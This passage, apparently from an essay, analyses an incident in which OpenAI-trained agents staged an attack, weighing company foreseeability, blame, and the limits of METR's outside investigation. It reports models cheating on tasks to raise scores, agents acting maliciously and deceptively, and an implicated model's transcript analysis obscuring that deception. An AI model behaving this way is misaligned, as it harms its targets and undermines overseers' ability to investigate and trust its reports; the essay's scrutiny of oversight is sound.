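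If OpenAI's responsibility depends on what it could foresee, describing the model as an agent may hurt the company. An owner who knew that their dog bites is in a worse position than one whose dog had never bitten anyone. OpenAI has acknowledged that models have cheated on tasks for years, and that cheating increased during the training of the model responsible, though it found this only in retrospect. The more plausible it is that agents trained this way will break rules to get a high score, the easier it was to foresee something like the break-in. OpenAI's technical report instead describes "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is how people describe accidents and would also fit a malfunctioning machine.

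The officials' response is weak evidence of how other people would respond, because state lawyers have good reason to focus on the company. The experiments on how wording affects blame gave mixed results. But the fifteen states' demands at least show that people can attribute an attack to AI agents and still blame the company.

The critics have better evidence in the limits on what outsiders could investigate. Under their agreement with OpenAI, the three investigators spent six days at the company and answered seven questions, nearly all about the agents' actions, reasoning and instructions. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the origin of the behavior in training, and the company's own investigation and remedies. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except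 where its report notes otherwise.

As a result, the public has a detailed outside account of how the agents organized themselves, but mostly OpenAI's own account of what its employees knew and decided. Canguilhem complained about people being hidden behind the machine, and that happened here, though because of the contract rather than the noun "agent". METR stated the limits openly. Still, a gripping story about agents makes it easy to forget the questions outsiders could not ask. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine the "motives" behind such behavior and how training and deployment produced them. Those investigators should also ask who received each warning and who had the power to stop the test.

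An assessor who insists that it was all calculation can make the opposite mistake. She might look for the person who ordered the attack, find nobody, and blame a faulty server. Although nobody chose the attack, people chose a training process that sometimes rewarded cheating, and she would need to ask what else the model had learned from it.

The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read in six days. They gave much of the work to AI agents, mostly running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. In one case, the model's analysis failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. METR has no specific evidence that this was intentional. Alombert would see machines reading what other machines had written, with too few people interpreting any of it. A misalignment researcher would worry that a model involved in the attack might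 conceal evidence about it. Both would have good reason to ask for more time and more human readers.
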